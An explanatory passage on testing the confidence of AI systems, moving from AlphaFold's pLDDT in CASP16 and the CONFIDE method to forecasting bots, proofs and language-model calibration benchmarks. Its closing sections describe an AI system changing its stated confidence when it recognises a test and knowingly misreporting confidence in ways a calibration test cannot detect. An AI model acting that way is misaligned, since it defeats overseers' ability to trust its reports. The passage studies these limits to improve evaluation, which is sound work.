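A low pLDDT can also be misread, because it may mark a region with no fixed shape to predict. Researchers can check this with cryo-EM. A cryo-EM map averages over many copies of the molecule, so a region that moves appears blurred, and researchers can measure the map's sharpness around each atom, called local resolution. Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2025), in *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, compared local resolution with predictors' confidence for six targets that had accurate models.

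Confidence agreed only weakly with local resolution, and only two of the six targets had any models for which the correlation exceeded 0.6. The differences among a group's own five models were a better guide to local resolution. Mulvaney and colleagues superimposed the five and measured how much each residue's position varied. This variation had correlations above 0.6 with local resolution on five of the six targets. They caution that nobody had asked the groups for five models that reflect a molecule's movement, and some may have submitted varied models for other reasons.

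In the honey bee protein vitellogenin, one loop had a pLDDT below 60 and was invisible in the map, as expected of a disordered region. A domain at the end of the chain was also invisible, but its pLDDT was high. This domain probably has a definite shape and swings on a flexible linker. The distances inside it stay the same as it moves, so the high score may be right. Low pLDDT is therefore fairly good evidence of disorder or flexibility, but high pLDDT doesn't show that a region stays in one place.

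### What the blind test leaves out

CASP could not have scored the confidence of that invisible domain. The lDDT starts from the atoms in the reference structure, so a residue that the experimenters couldn't see has no distances to compare. If an experiment reveals none of a protein's 60 disordered residues, a system gets the same score whether it gives each of them a pLDDT of 90 or 30. AlphaFold3 tends to predict compact shapes in disordered regions, and it can do so without a penalty in a blind round, whatever confidence it assigns them.

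The targets are also limited to proteins whose structures experimenters manage to solve. Proteins that yield good crystals or sharp cryo-EM maps are more likely to be included, and they tend to be more rigid. CASP obtained about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, while AlphaFold models are available for some 200 million proteins.

CASP wanted difficult targets for CASP17, so it told experimenters that a protein was probably unsuitable if AlphaFold3 could already model it well. This makes the round a better test of the systems' weaknesses, but the failure rate on these targets will overstate the rate on ordinary proteins. The rule could also exclude proteins on which AlphaFold3 is confident and wrong. Experimenters can compare its model with a finished structure, but until they have one, they may have to judge the model by AlphaFold3's confidence, and would then reject such a protein.

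The reference structures are no longer fully independent of the systems under test. Some regions in the map of target H1272, a large muscle protein complex, were too blurred to show the path of the chain, so the experimenters filled them with AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 models. An AlphaFold prediction could be wrong in those regions and still match the reference perfectly. Mulvaney and colleagues don't consider those regions a reliable standard.

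The opposite problem occurs when a prediction is right and the reference is wrong. In target T1234, the experimenters had built one proline in its common form, while many predictors had built it in a rare one. The map fit the rare form better. A high confidence score for the rare form would have counted as an error until someone checked the map.

### CONFIDE as a remedy

Gao and colleagues propose a way to detect confident mistakes without any experimental data. They call a model a hallucination if its pLDDT is high and its atoms are, on average, far from their true positions. Their method uses information from the diffusion process by which AlphaFold3 and similar systems build a structure:

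1. As the system removes noise step by step, the method records the network's internal values at each step.
2. It turns the path of these values into a score called CODE. A high CODE is meant to indicate that the protein's chain is hard to fold without getting stuck in a wrong shape.
3. It combines CODE with pLDDT to give a final score, CONFIDE.

Gao and colleagues' evidence that CODE reflects difficult folding is its correlation of −0.82 with the folding speed of small proteins, compared with 0.33 for pLDDT. The sample is very small. They describe it as 16 proteins, but the three p-values they report all fit a sample of 11. With 16 proteins, a correlation of −0.82 would have a p-value of about 0.0001, but they give 0.002. Folding speed is also another thing that pLDDT was never meant to predict, so the comparison doesn't show that CODE is better at finding errors.

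The tests on molecular glues, drugs that make two proteins stick together, are more relevant. Predicting the three-part complex is difficult, and the rank correlation with the average position error was 0.73 for CONFIDE and 0.42 for pLDDT. But position error over a whole complex depends heavily on how the proteins are arranged, which pLDDT measures poorly, so PAE or ipTM would have been a stronger baseline. Gao and colleagues attribute much of CODE's advantage to models in which atoms overlap. A simple program can find those by measuring distances, and AlphaFold3's own ranking already penalises them.

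CODE's developers claim gains in many other tasks, including a 13% improvement in the success rate for one set of designed binding proteins and a correlation of 0.83 with the changes in BTK's binding to fenebrutinib. If CODE carries information that pLDDT lacks, it could be especially useful to protein designers, at least until they start optimising their sequences for it too. All these tests were retrospective, and the developers chose both the data and the comparisons. A blind test would be harder to arrange than for pLDDT. Assessors can't calculate CODE from a finished model, so predictors would have to submit it with their structures.

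## What carries over to testing the confidence of other AI systems?

CASP's assessors can check whether AlphaFold's confidence is justified without being better than it at predicting protein structures. They need true answers for a sample of cases, and the system must report its confidence before those answers are available. The same reasoning should apply to any AI system that outperforms the people checking it. A person who can't forecast the weather can check a forecaster by counting how often it rained on days given a 70% chance of rain.

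The answers also have to come from someone other than the developers. According to *Introduction to Protein Structure Prediction* (2017), CASP began because people had claimed several times to have solved protein structure prediction. Such claims are easy to make when developers choose their own test cases.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to test language models, which are programs trained to continue text. It has 116 tasks based on laboratory experiments. In each task, the system ranks a set of candidates, such as chemical reactions that differ in one ingredient, by an outcome that the experimenters measured. A separate grading program holds the measurements. For 16 of the tasks, the experiments were unpublished, so no system could have found or memorised the results. But the paper scored only the rankings and did not ask the systems how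 confident they were, so it does not show whether they are less confident when they are wrong.

### Why AlphaFold's confidence is unusually easy to test

In CASP, the answer comes from a laboratory that had no part in the prediction. Error is measured on a continuous scale, so even one residue with a pLDDT of 90 and an lDDT of 40 shows an error of 50 points. By contrast, an assessor learns very little from one event that was given a 90% chance and didn't happen. AlphaFold gives a confidence value for every residue, and a single round covers many thousands of residues. Its developers trained the confidence output directly on the errors in AlphaFold's own structure models, with no reward for overstating or understating them.

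Language-model systems produce many other kinds of output, and few meet all these conditions.

| Condition | Forecasts of events | Mathematical proofs | Open-ended research claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| an independent answer arrives later | yes, if the question has a deadline and clear criteria | yes for formal proofs; otherwise experts must judge | sometimes, from a new experiment |
| error has a continuous scale | only for numerical questions | no | only if the claim predicts a measurement |
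| each part has its own confidence | rarely | possible for each step | possible, if someone separates the claims |
| cases are numerous | yes, for short-term events | yes for exercises, not for major new theorems | no |
| developers can train confidence on true errors | yes, with past questions | yes, with formal proofs | rarely |
| misreporting brings no gain | yes, if the score rewards honest probabilities | depends on the training | depends on the training |

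### Forecasts of events

Forecasting is the closest equivalent to CASP. The system gives a probability before the event, and the outcome is then used to score it. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, points out that developers can't train a system on answers that don't exist yet. The main drawback is that a test needs many questions, because most have only a yes-or-no outcome. To measure a success rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points, an assessor needs about 250 independent forecasts made with the same stated confidence. Forecasts of events with a common cause, such as several prices that depend on one election, add less information than independent ones.

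In early 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 forecasting bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the best bots and compared them with the combined human forecasts. The bot team's average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where a negative score means the humans did better. The same comparison in the second quarter of 2025 had given −20.03, so the gap had almost closed. Individual bots did worse than the team, and nine of the ten professionals beat all of them. Combining forecasts probably cancels some of the errors in each system's probabilities, but a user with only one system doesn't get that benefit.

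In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show a difference, though there may still be one. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare superforecasters with systems that answered later questions.

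Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this frozen baseline in *Not So Fast*. A superforecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that when several systems are tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. PLMFold's narrow lead in CASP16 raised the same doubt. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

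An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results and warns that the systems are sometimes too confident. Live tournaments are still stronger evidence than the earlier claims of superhuman forecasting described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, because those claims relied on questions whose answers were already known.

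These scores combine calibration with knowledge of the subject, so they don't show how often events with a stated chance of 90% happen. A system can also get good probabilities from someone else. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price is a public estimate of each event's probability. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a forecasting company, claims that leading systems added almost nothing to these prices across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. If that is right, the systems' probabilities may be accurate mainly because the market prices were. Most of the best groups in CASP16 likewise relied on AlphaFold3 for their confidence scores. Questions without a market price would better test whether a system can judge its own uncertainty.

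Developers can also train forecasting systems on past outcomes. Some companies replay old questions, giving the system only the data available at the time, and then adjust their methods. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that also corrects its probabilities separately for each source of questions, because a correction that works for one source may not work for another. The system had the best score on 400 past questions, but a live round would be stronger evidence.

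### Mathematical proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If an AI system states how likely such a proof is to be correct, the program can immediately check whether it is, even if no mathematician could have found the proof. This makes the stated confidence easy to test but not very useful, since the user can run the check instead.

Confidence is more useful where the proof-checking program can't help. Before starting, a system could estimate its chance of finding a proof within an hour, and assessors could compare these estimates with its success rate. Someone also has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

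Experts have to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and they may miss mistakes, particularly if the argument is too hard for them to follow. Their verdict is therefore weaker evidence than an experimental structure. One solution would be to record the system's confidence in many such proofs and then translate a random sample into a formal language so that a computer can check them. The sample has to be random because the proofs that are easiest to translate may also be the most likely to be right.

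A system could state its confidence in each step of a proof, as AlphaFold does for each residue. But one false step can invalidate the whole proof because later steps may rely on it, whereas a badly predicted loop usually leaves the rest of a protein model usable. If a proof has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

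### Open-ended research claims

A research report by an AI system may claim that a drug slows a disease, that an earlier study was flawed, or that a method is promising. Some of these claims are too vague to check, and others would take years to check. The tasks set by Tu and colleagues avoid this problem by turning a research question into a prediction about measurements.

The systems had modest success on these tasks. On the 100 public tasks, the best configuration's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measured order, where random rankings would average zero. On the 16 unpublished tasks, 12 of the 13 configurations did significantly better than chance. The public tasks are less representative because Tu and colleagues chose many of them for difficulty, which they judged mainly by one system's scores in a pilot.

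The rankings also agreed much more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A user who took agreement among several systems as a sign of accuracy would therefore be too confident. Consensus methods failed in the same way on one CASP15 complex.

Stated confidence would be easy to add to this test. For each pair of candidates, the system could state the probability that it had ordered them correctly. A task with 13 candidates has 78 pairs, though these are far from independent.

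Testing a system's confidence in free-text claims requires someone to first decide how good each answer is. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared an AI judge with three human evaluators on 60 written answers. The judge's scores differed from the humans' by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the correlation was only 0.34. This can happen if most answers received similar scores. In that case, the small average difference is weak evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and if a test relied on the judge, its grading errors could look like errors in the system's confidence.

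### How well do language models state their confidence?

A language model can give a percentage with any answer, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it.

Language models do have something closer to pLDDT, the probability they assign to each possible next word. Their first stage of training adjusts these probabilities using cross-entropy, the same type of loss that AlphaFold2 uses for pLDDT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for the four answers were well calibrated after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a later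 stage that rewards preferred outputs.

A system may contain useful information about its accuracy even when its stated confidence is poor. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the systems it tested had a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated values to match the internal signal greatly reduced the calibration error. Stated confidence can be especially uninformative in small systems. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), systems with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

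The largest public comparison uses the 2,500 difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each system gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and Scale Labs lists the results under the same title. The calibration error is similar to the ECE used earlier for ipTM, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

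When the exam came out in early 2025, the systems answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. By autumn 2026, the leading system had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Two systems with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, had calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The second is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its error would have been about the same if it had reported 97% confidence in every answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer system, is listed with an accuracy of 46.1%, but its calibration error is not given.

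These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The exam included only questions that several leading systems had failed to answer correctly, which favoured questions that such systems answer confidently and wrongly. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a correct, confident response counts as a confident mistake.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better in *ConfidenceBench*, a test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and asked 15 systems for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts that only someone who was there could know. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time,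 so its confidence gave some information about which answers were right.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. A system that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would be expected to score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that. The worst score was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The sample is small, but the two tests gave very different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is among the best at stating its confidence on one set of questions and badly overconfident on the other. Part of the difference comes from the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Even so, a calibration figure means little without a description of the questions used.

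### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Many tests give developers a reason to discourage honest uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

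They propose telling the system how the test will score its answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. If a system answers a question at the first penalty but not at the second, it is acting as though its confidence lies between 75% and 90%. An assessor can thus measure confidence through the system's choices as well as the numbers it states.

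Kalai and colleagues ran four leading systems on 4,326 SimpleQA questions to show how ordinary scoring discourages caution. Each system answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four systems but also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

### What a blind test can detect

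People who rate answers often prefer confident ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, so a system trained on their ratings may learn to express more confidence than its accuracy justifies. A blind test can easily detect this, for example, if answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time. The test can't show whether training on human ratings caused the gap, but users don't need to know the cause to distrust the stated confidence.

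A system may state its confidence differently when it recognises a test, and this is harder to rule out for a language model than for AlphaFold. AlphaFold computes pLDDT in the same way for a CASP target and for a user's protein. A language model responds to the wording of a request, and a request for a letter from A to D with a percentage looks like an exam. Stating the penalties makes the test more obvious. Kalai and colleagues want systems to guess when a test rewards guessing and to abstain when it doesn't, so good behaviour under stated penalties may not carry over to use without them.

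An AI system may detect that it is being tested even when the answers are secret. Assessors could instead record confidence statements from ordinary use and later check a random sample of them, so that the system could not identify in advance which statements would be checked. If its calibration was clearly worse in ordinary use than on similar test questions, one possible explanation would be that it had detected the test.

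Even this would miss rare misreporting. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 90%. If the statements are honest, about 100 answers will be wrong, give or take about 9. If the system instead knows that five of the answers are false and reports 90% anyway, the expected number of wrong answers rises to 104.5, well within normal variation. A calibration test measures how often a system is wrong at a given level of confidence, so it can't show that a particular mistake was deliberate.

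The checked cases may also be easier than the ones that matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that their success may not extend to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Assessors can check such a forecast only if the condition comes true. Even then, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they can't directly measure the election result's effect.

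A blind test can show whether calibration gets worse as cases become harder or take longer to resolve, but it can't reveal errors in cases whose answers never become known. If calibration does get worse, users should expect still larger errors beyond the range of the test. If it doesn't, they have some reason to trust the system's confidence there, though they are still extrapolating. Assessors could extend the range by recording a system's confidence on questions that will take years to answer, but users will probably have moved to a newer system by the time the answers are known.
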